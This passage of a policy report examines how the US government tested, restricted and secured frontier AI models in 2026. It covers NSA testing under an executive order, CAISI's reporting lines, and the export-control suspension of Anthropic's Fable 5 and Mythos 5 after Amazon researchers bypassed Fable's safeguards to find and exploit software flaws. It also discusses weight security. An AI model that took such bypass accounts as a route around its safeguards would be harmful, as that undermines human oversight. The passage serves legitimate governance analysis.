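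The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful test prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. The percentages imply that nearly three quarters of these were harmful, which would leave only 80 or 90 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags one or two in every hundred harmless conversations could easily flag none in a sample that small.

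Almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless, so even a low error rate could produce more false alarms than real ones. When Anthropic used the classifier on some of Claude's traffic in 2025, it flagged conversations that were only about events in the Middle East. A second system, which assesses several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged suspicious prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

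The numbers are less impressive than they look, but the collaboration is valuable because NNSA helped Anthropic, a private company, without revealing weapons secrets. Other agencies could do the same for biology. Anthropic said it would share the approach with rival developers through an industry body, but using it is voluntary, so developers that don't want to know the results can decline.

### Executive Order 14409

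In May 2026 the Washington Post reported that spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which put the NSA at the centre of a new process. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it knows a great deal about hacking. The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out these steps:

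1. The treasury secretary, the NSA and CISA have 60 days to design classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities". They consult White House officials and NIST.
2. The same group works out how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
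3. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If so, it may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as power companies repair their systems early.
5. Nobody may read this part of the order as authorising a compulsory licence or approval for a new model.

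Under the second step, the NSA director certainly decides which models qualify, but the wording could also mean that the director sets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as giving the director both roles, and objects that the same official writes the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. NIST has a say in designing the tests but isn't among those the director must consult about a particular model.

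Under the order, the 30 days come before the model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public might get the model later.

A company may withhold its model without breaking any rule. It has less choice about the label, because the NSA's tests don't require the developer's agreement (Breaking Defense, 2026), but in practice the NSA would struggle to rate an unreleased model without the developer's help. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects the voluntary arrangement to become harder to refuse as more competitors join. It also warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models will qualify, because the criteria are secret, and that foreign developers may hesitate to give a model to an American spy agency.

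The White House said it had finished its framework by the deadline, The Next Web reported. Officials went over a draft with leading companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Secrecy makes sense for the tests, because a published test is easy to train for, but less sense for basic facts such as which officials are responsible. Nolan's sources said that a mixture of officials would review models and that nobody had clearly defined "national-security risk", one of the conditions for including a model.

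The White House also told developers that open-weight models would be outside the programme, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). This is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall published weights after a bad test result. CAISI can still download an open-weight model once it is public, but so can criminals. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all" models. He didn't say which companies were taking part.

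The order's tests cover only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but exceptionally good at virology could miss the threshold. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum told the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs to help industry protect advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this could include joint testing. NNSA might use that as a basis to test models for nuclear weapons knowledge, but the memorandum's purpose is security, and it does not instruct agencies to test every frontier model for weapons knowledge.

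Chemical and biological testing therefore still falls mainly to CAISI. In May 2026 NIST said the task force's tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Nuclear testing depends on NNSA and on whatever each developer has agreed with it. The hacking tests now overlap. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

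### Who the testers answer to

CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. In June, reports emerged that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and Senator Budd (2026) wrote about them to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Some conclusions have still become public, such as NIST's rating of Zhipu's model.

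The addressees turned out to be well chosen. In October The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Kratsios. Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised the report. An unnamed White House officialsaid the officials were moving because coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made decisions about AI.

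On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who requested anonymity to protect current staff. Critics worry that the White House could alter or bury findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. It needs the money, as its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

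The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI. Instead, it said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked a council of scientific advisers to report on the risks. The only explanation so far is the anonymous official's comment about coordination.

The explanation is plausible because Cairncross and Kratsios also advise the NSA director on which models to designate, so the move could bring CAISI's testers closer to a decision they had been left out of. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result. But an informal reporting line is worrying because it leaves few records. If a White House aide phones to ask whether a finding needs to sound so alarming, a junior scientist may not know whether this is a question or an order. The White House is also trying to promote American AI, which gives it a reason to prefer reassuring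 results.

CAISI could make quiet interference harder by regularly publishing which models it had tested, for which dangers, and roughly what it concluded, while keeping the dangerous details secret.

### Three tests for one model

Suppose that Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, might also know something about the design of nuclear weapons. It would then need three tests, and as of late 2026 they would probably go like this:

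| Danger | Likely tester | Basis | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | NSA with other officials, and possibly CAISI | Executive Order 14409 | The company can decline |
| Growing a dangerous virus | CAISI, with borrowed biologists | CAISI's agreement with the company | The order sets no biology test or threshold |
| Designing a nuclear weapon | NNSA | A separate arrangement with the company | There may be no arrangement |

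The company offers Heron to the government 30 days before its trusted partners are due to get it. The NSA has its tests ready and finishes in a week. CAISI asks the national laboratories for two virologists, but the better one is busy until the end of the month. NNSA needs the model on a top secret computer, and installing it there and completing everyone's paperwork takes nearly three weeks.

On day 30, the company has a firm answer about hacking, a partial answer about viruses and no answer about nuclear weapons. No one is responsible for telling it whether to wait. If it goes ahead, it will have complied with the order, and its sales staff can truthfully say that the government tested Heron.

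If the virus test had gone badly, CAISI could have asked the company to delay, and most companies probably would have agreed. If this one had refused, officials would have had to find another legal power, as they did in June when they applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models.

Separate testers can also miss dangers that combine their fields. Heron might be able to break into a university's network, find unpublished data on a pathogen and explain how to use it. The NSA would rate the break-in as moderately good hacking, and the virologists wouldn't see it because they only asked Heron questions.

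If the company planned to publish Heron's weights, the White House programme wouldn't cover it at all.

### One tester or a hub

Giving one agency the whole job would solve some of these problems. The company would deal with one office and one deadline. There would be fewer copies of an unreleased model to guard, and Congress would know whom to blame for a missed danger.

It is hard to find an agency that could do it, though. The NSA has excellent security and hackers, but it would have to recruit chemists and biologists. It also breaks into foreign networks, so companies may suspect that it would rather exploit a software flaw that Heron finds than help fix it. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, argues that this work belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". NNSA's experts know nuclear weapons but would have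 little to offer a bank. CAISI has good relations with developers, but it would need years to build weapons knowledge that other agencies already have, and NNSA couldn't share some of that knowledge.

The alternative is a hub, in which one office receives the model, keeps it on secure computers, brings in specialists from other agencies to test it, and combines their results. The United States already had most of this on paper before June 2026. CAISI was supposed to be industry's main contact for testing, its agreements allowed evaluators from across government to take part, and TRAINS gave it a list of people to call. The executive order then added a second entry point for testing hacking capabilities.

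A hub seems the better choice, mainly because the necessary experts already work in different places and would be difficult to move. But they would still report to their own agencies, so an NNSA physicist with a warhead inspection scheduled would do that before testing a model. Homeland Security's weapons office had the same trouble when it tried to coordinate agencies it didn't control. Written agreements would help if they specified which people each agency must lend and how many days it has to send them.

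The hub would also need a rule for late results. In export licensing, the Commerce Department may treat a department that misses its deadline as having no objection. That works tolerably for machines with known properties, but it would work poorly for AI testing, because the missing result may be the one that matters. The hub should count a late test as unfinished and tell the company so in writing. The company might still go ahead, but it couldn't claim that the government had cleared the model.

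Some of the secrecy would remain. NNSA might be able to tell the hub only whether Heron's nuclear knowledge was acceptable, not why. The hub's staff would have to trust NNSA's judgment, which is uncomfortable but probably unavoidable.

An outside check would make the NSA's process easier to trust. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Officials would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day window. The centres also get much of their work from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well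 placed to catch technical errors but might be less willing to tell an important customer that its whole approach was wrong.

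## Who should control the transfer of models and access to them

A tester that finds a dangerous ability in a model can usually only ask the developer to withhold the model. In June 2026, the US government went beyond asking and used export control. This was handled by the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already decides which foreign customers may buy sensitive machines, chips and software.

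### Why BIS is the obvious candidate

Three departments impose most of the restrictions on what Americans supply to foreigners, and *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes the division between them as clear. Treasury handles sanctions, State licenses weapons and Commerce's BIS licenses dual-use exports. A model that can both keep business accounts and hack into a bank is clearly dual-use. The Energy Department's rules on sharing know-how apply only to nuclear technology and assistance.

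BIS can control an item by listing it publicly. It can also control an unlisted item based on who will receive it or how they will use it. Sharing controlled technology within the United States can also count as an export. If a firm in Ohio shows controlled drawings to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to China, called a deemed export. This rule matters a great deal for AI because many of the people who build American models are not American.

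BIS also has licensing officers, investigators and an established process for consulting State, Energy and Defense, and it is in the same department as CAISI. No other agency would start with as much. Its recent record is less encouraging. As of July 2026, it had not added anyone to its Entity List of restricted foreign organisations since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures S&P Global (2026) takes from a Washington think tank. That may reflect trade policy more than workload, but BIS was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

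Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, officials are supposed to consider three factors before controlling an emerging technology. These are how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. Cremean thinks many controls on AI software would do badly on these criteria, and that any new ones should be narrow.

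### The 2025 rule on model weights

BIS first tried to control AI models in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. Sending such weights to any country would require a licence, and BIS would refuse applications by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule also applied to some closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. It left out open-weight models because, as Reddie notes, nobody can practically contain them after publication.

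Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reports that BIS stopped enforcing the rule in the meantime. According to Reddie, BIS was still not enforcing the licence requirement for weights in June 2026.

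The rule's one real advantage was that a developer could work out in advance whether it applied. But its threshold measured computing rather than danger, so a smaller model distilled from a rival's could have fallen below it and still been very good at hacking. The rule also would not have resolved the dispute of June 2026, because it covered only weights, and the government wanted to stop people from using a model whose weights they never received.

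### The order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who would use it to defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters story in the Miami Herald).

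Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, but also competes with it. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the treasury secretary, which set off 24 hours of scrambling inside the government, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

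At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's central sentence, which covers both ordinary and deemed exports. "Foreign person" means, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order also applied to some Anthropic employees.

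Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It switched off both models for everybody, Americans included.

Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called it narrow and said that the flaws it uncovered were minor and already known. The company later ran the same material through eight other models, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a clear interest in this result, but Lutnick's letter contained no technical evidence to compare it with.

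Over the weekend more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Commerce to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) asks what standard the department applied, whether other models would meet it, whether anyone gave Anthropic a chance to fix the fault first, and who will decide when the models can return.

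Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on a list, including their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick could change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos returned first despite its weaker safeguards, but officials knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could open a Fable account.

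On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, though some accounts give 30 June, the date the legal restriction ended. A set of approved US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 after 26 June, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still arranging access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

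Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government's own testers at CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, even though the weakness of the earlier safeguards had prompted the order.

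CAISI's earlier role is less clear. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that CAISI, another part of the department, was responsible for that. His answer shows who was supposed to assess the risk, but not whether CAISI had examined the Amazon report before Lutnick signed the letter.

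### Whether anyone had exported anything

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a published rule or public comment period. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler confirmed that the letters don't need approval from State, Defense and Energy, so those departments had no formal chance to object, as they would have had over the export of a single carbon fibre machine.

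The letter cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets BIS require a licence when an item might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for this concern, but that using the power to restrict every foreigner was unprecedented. The other power lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The four House members asked whether Commerce had first consulted other agencies and notified the public, as they believed the statute required.

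Both powers apply to exports, so the order's legality depends largely on what the export was.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls model weights the cleanest fit for export controls, because the weights are the technology itself. A French engineer who works with the weights at Anthropic's offices probably receives a deemed export. But customers don't receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have left nearly all of Fable's users unaffected, while locking out some of the people best placed to repair its safeguards.

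To cover customers, Commerce had to treat using the model as an export, although its own past guidance suggests it isn't one. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet isn't an export if the user doesn't receive the source code or other technology. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 rule, technology counts as released only if it actually becomes known to the other person. A theoretical chance of access isn't enough, and seeing an item briefly may not be either. Somebody who types a question into Fable gets an answer but learns almost nothing about how the model works.

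Commerce's best reply is that access does give away some of the technology if a rival can copy a model's skills by collecting enough of its answers, which is called distillation. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed export rule doesn't cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code that a person wrote. The comparison is helpful but not conclusive, because Chinese companies have reportedly distilled American models on an industrial scale. But that would be a reason to restrict accounts that seem to be copying a model, and most foreign users of Fable were presumably using it for ordinary tasks such as fixing spreadsheets.

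The House of Representatives has also acted as though BIS lacks this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of technology that already needs an export licence. The bill would be largely pointless if BIS could already do this. It had not become law by the time of the order.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that the individual answers are exports. The export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. An answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might qualify, and the user clearly receives it. The theory would also fit weapons advice. If a model gave a foreign customer unpublished details of a centrifuge part, the answer would be much like the drawings in the Ohio office.

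Lutnick's letter restricted two whole models without identifying the controlled items that their answers might help somebody make. Rozenshtein argues that Commerce could justify a blanket ban only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

Anthropic could also have argued that its software was exempt because the rules exclude software already widely available to the public. The Harvard essay considers this argument plausible. But it is hard to reconcile with the argument that customers never received any software, and a court might not have let the company use both.

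Treasury's sanctions powers wouldn't have been a better fit. They cover more kinds of transaction than export law does, and the sanctions on Russia already ban some cloud services. But most of these powers come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which doesn't allow the president to restrict "informational materials", and those may well include a chatbot's answers. Treasury also has no equivalent to the "is informed" letter. The president has declared a separate emergency over communications technology, but the resulting powers are meant to keep foreign products out of American networks rather than to restrict American exports.

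A court could have settled some of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm to its business "existential". Besides the arguments about exports, Legion relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. The doctrine had been central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the administration's emergency tariffs.

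Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a 31 July notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on the order, so Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer. Commerce might win the next case, since courts usually uphold agencies' export decisions. But a judge who defers to officials on whether an item is dangerous may not defer to them on whether anyone exported it.

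### How well the order worked

Loveless, an export lawyer, makes the best case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials believed a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking skills, Loveless argues, the cautious course was to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Officials can reverse a suspension in an afternoon, but they can't take back what a hostile intelligence service has learned. They also had few alternatives, because the president's executive order of 2 June had ruled out compulsory licensing under its testing programme. Export law was therefore the quickest way to bind a company that, by Sacks's account, had already refused a request.

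Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff, computing power and prompt warnings about new bypasses. Some of this continued existing work, so the order doesn't account for all of it. But other developers will have noticed what happened. Kessler told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

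Loveless's argument justifies the first few days of the shutdown much better than the rest. Anthropic's engineers were meeting officials almost every day, and checking whether other models could find the same flaws shouldn't take two weeks. If other models could, shutting down Fable did little to keep those skills from foreign spies, who could have used a Chinese model. The 2018 statute's questions about foreign development and likely effectiveness seem to have been worth asking.

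The order was also crude, because it sorted people by nationality. Suppose BIS applied the same kind of order to Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, and the company managed to check everyone's passport:

| Person | If BIS controls only the weights | If BIS controls use by foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| French engineer working with the weights in California | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
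| Nurse in Toronto using Heron online | Unaffected | Needs a licence |
| Foreign spy with a false American identity | Unaffected | Breaks the rule, perhaps unnoticed |
| American graduate student trying to grow a dangerous virus | Unaffected | Unaffected |

An order like this would block the nurse but not the student. That is a serious weakness if the purpose is to prevent AI-assisted weapons proliferation, because an attacker's nationality makes no difference to the victims. Export controls are better suited to keeping a capability away from a foreign government, but even that works only if the company can tell who its customers really are.

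Many businesses other than the developer would also have to do the checking. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that businesses might have to keep foreign employees and contractors from using a controlled model even indirectly, through internal tools that send it requests automatically. A hospital with a controlled model built into its scheduling software could break export law without knowing that BIS rules applied to it.

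The lack of a published standard may have done the most lasting damage. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. On the day Mythos became partly available again, OpenAI limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Other developers could not tell from either case what would lead the government to send them a letter.

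It was also hard to rule out a grudge as a motive for the June order. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The technical worry may have been entirely sincere, but without a written standard or a published finding, outsiders had little way to check. Rasser points out that the process began with one company's private report about another, which is the sort of industry influence people fear from a formal regulator.

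Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have started drafting a common scale for judging bypasses. Anthropic's proposal would rate a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily somebody could find it. Fable's bypass would apparently have scored low on the first measure. With such a scale, Lutnick could have cited a score and Anthropic could have disputed it. Companies shouldn't be the only ones to write the standard for when the government may shut them down, but CAISI could test their draft and publish its own version.

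BIS could also make its side more predictable. Mayer Brown suggests using the control list's holding category, which is for new items that don't yet have a permanent entry. BIS could describe the abilities it considers a concern, and the same description would apply to every developer. The description would have to be vague in places, because a full account of dangerous hacking skills would help hackers.

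BIS's ordinary licensing procedure should work quite well for some transfers. If a developer wants to install Heron's weights in a data centre in the Persian Gulf, for example, BIS knows what is being transferred and who will receive it, and has time to decide. The procedure could also work for a powerful model with a few hundred vetted customers, which is roughly what the list attached to the 26 June letter provided for Mythos.

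For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, the Remote Access Security Act could give BIS clearer authority over foreign users, but it wouldn't cover an American student or establish how dangerous a bypass of the chatbot's safeguards was. CAISI should assess that danger, and the government needs a power to act that doesn't depend on the user's nationality. Rasser proposes that Congress create such a power, with remedies ranging from a simple repair to a temporary shutdown. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) add that any new AI law will mean little if officials can get around it with a private letter, so they want Congress to hold export orders to the same standards.

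### Weights that are already public

Export controls can do very little once a model's weights are published. The rules exempt software that is already widely available, and nobody needs a licence to download the weights.

BIS might be able to act just before publication, while the weights are private and the exemption doesn't yet apply. It could in principle use an "is informed" letter to tell an American developer that posting Heron's weights online would be an export to everywhere. The developer would probably reply that publishing is speech. A mathematician made a similar argument in the 1990s against the export rules on publishing encryption code, and a panel of federal appeals judges ruled in 1999 that the rules violated the First Amendment. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court could decide. A court might give weights less protection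 than code because they are a long list of numbers that people can't read, but BIS would still be taking a considerable legal risk.

If the publisher is foreign, as with the strongest open-weight models from China, BIS can't send it a useful letter. It can put the company on the Entity List, as it did with Zhipu, and refuse licences for the advanced chips the company would need to train its next model. These measures may delay that model, but they don't affect the copies already in circulation.

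Commerce could also use its powers over foreign communications technology to keep a particular model out of power grids and telephone networks in the United States. It has been slow to use these powers elsewhere. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, asked Kessler why BIS had not acted on a nine-month-old request from four committee chairmen to apply them to chipmaking equipment and undersea cables. Banning a model from power grids and telephone networks would protect them from hidden flaws in the model, but not from an attacker abroad who uses it to break in.

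When the next strong Chinese model appears, CAISI, rather than BIS, will probably be the most useful part of the Commerce Department, because it can test a published model and warn people about it without any power over the developer.

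## Who should guard model weights and respond to misuse

Export controls can't retrieve a stolen model, so somebody has to prevent the theft. The company that owns the servers will always do most of that work. But it doesn't know everything that foreign intelligence services can do, and it wouldn't suffer all the harm from a theft. Government also has to prepare for customers who ask a model for help with a weapon.

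### How nuclear plants prepare for attackers

The owner of a nuclear power plant pays for its guards, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides what kind of attacker they must be able to defeat. The NRC calls this imagined attacker the design basis threat and requires plants to defend against it "with high assurance". It keeps the details secret, but *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, describes the attacker in outline as a well-trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives.

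The NRC uses information from intelligence and law enforcement agencies to define the threat that nuclear plants must prepare for, and revises that definition when the danger changes. Since 2007, plants have had to assume that attackers may split into teams and enter from several points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then tests the guards with a mock attack. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* dates these exercises to 1991, and Congress now requires one at each plant at least every three years. An owner therefore can't save money by assuming a weaker attacker.

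A similar system for AI would start by describing the thieves a company must keep out, who might be a lone criminal, a gang that bribes an employee, or a spy agency with years to spend. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a five-level security scale for model weights and warned that developers would need to invest far more in security than they were on course to. Some developers refer to the scale in their security plans, but no federal law requires them to meet any of its levels.

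NRC rules exempt nuclear plant owners from defending against an enemy government, because that is the military's job. A similar exemption wouldn't suit AI developers, because foreign governments are the most capable thieves they face. Few companies could keep them out alone, so the government would have to help with the defence as well as inspect it.

### What the agencies can do now

As of late 2026, no US agency does for AI developers what the NRC does for nuclear plants. Several do parts of the work:

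| Body | Main contribution | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's AI Security Center | Intelligence on threats, guidance, joint testing | Nothing on a developer's own commercial servers |
| CISA | Public warnings and technical advice | Very little from a private developer |
| FBI | Investigating theft and fraud | Evidence, usually through a court or grand jury |
| Defense and Energy departments | Research, vetting and security help | Whatever their contracts with a company require |

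The most relevant instruction is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. The memorandum is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence agencies quickly, but one paragraph covers protecting American models from threats that include distillation. It gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA until 3 October to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence, helping to vet staff, staging mock attacks and strengthening data centres.

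The vetting could be especially useful, since a company can't check job applicants against secret files. But a company can decline all of it. The directive also leaves the Commerce Department off its list of recipients, even though the department's CAISI has agreements with developers. It gives the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, no part in the partnerships.

A developer that guarded its weights carelessly wouldn't clearly violate the directive's policies. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate those policies. That could hurt, because eight AI companies agreed in May to supply the military's classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. But the policies concern AI that the government itself uses. For example, one policy bars suppliers from being able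 to switch off a model the military depends on.

The NSA's firmest authority has a similar limit. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out the NSA director's role as "National Manager" for national security systems, which are government systems for intelligence, military and classified work. That role would cover a copy of Heron on a classified Pentagon network, but not the original on the company's servers.

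The FBI has real powers, but it mostly uses them after a crime. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder to capture executives' conversations about the company's technology. A prosecution may deter future spies, but it can't recover information that has already leaked. A later RAND report finds this kind of know-how much harder to contain than model weights, because it is spread across documents, messages and people's memories.

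For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. Interviewees found the number of agency contacts confusing and some of the information agencies provided useless. One said the government sent too many technical details that companies could get themselves, and too little analysis to guide executives' decisions. The study recommends a single federal contact for developers and suggests that CISA or the NSA may suit intelligence work better than CAISI. Under the June directive, agencies need only coordinate their approaches "when practicable".

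### Leaving security to the companies

One can reasonably argue that government should do no more than this. Developers already want to protect models that were expensive to train. The leading companies have money and expert staff, and several have published security commitments. Strict rules could slow them down while Chinese rivals face none, and small firms would struggle most with the cost of compliance.

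Detailed rules might also be premature, because a regulator that wrote precise requirements today could end up basing them on guesses. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 recommended measures for protecting weights with existing security standards and found that several had no formal standard.

The main reply is that the developer bears only part of the harm. The company would lose a valuable product if terrorists stole Heron, but it has little commercial reason to spend enough to protect the other people who might be killed. Competition makes this worse, because a company that pauses to fix its security may fall behind its rivals. Suppliers are another weak point. A letter published by the Office of Representative Latta mentions reports that unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through an outside vendor, although they didn't take the weights.

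Relying on companies to police their own security has left gaps in other industries. American health companies once assessed their own protection of patients' records, and when the government began auditing them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors vouched for their own cybersecurity until a 2019 audit found that some didn't use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The electricity industry had voluntary standards for years, but some companies didn't follow them, and the industry's standards body asked Congress for the power to enforce them.

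This evidence shows that voluntary security can leave large gaps, but it doesn't show how well regulation closes them. Mitch and colleagues couldn't establish which system produced the best security, because there is little public data on how well companies performed under each one. Regulators can also fall behind. The old chemical security programme hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade.

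The nuclear system offers a sensible compromise. Developers could choose most of their own security methods, but the government would decide what kind of thief they must be able to stop and check whether they could. The NSA and FBI are best placed to describe that threat. A civilian agency should carry out the inspections, because companies that distrust the NSA as a tester would probably distrust it as an inspector too.

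### Complaints about distillation

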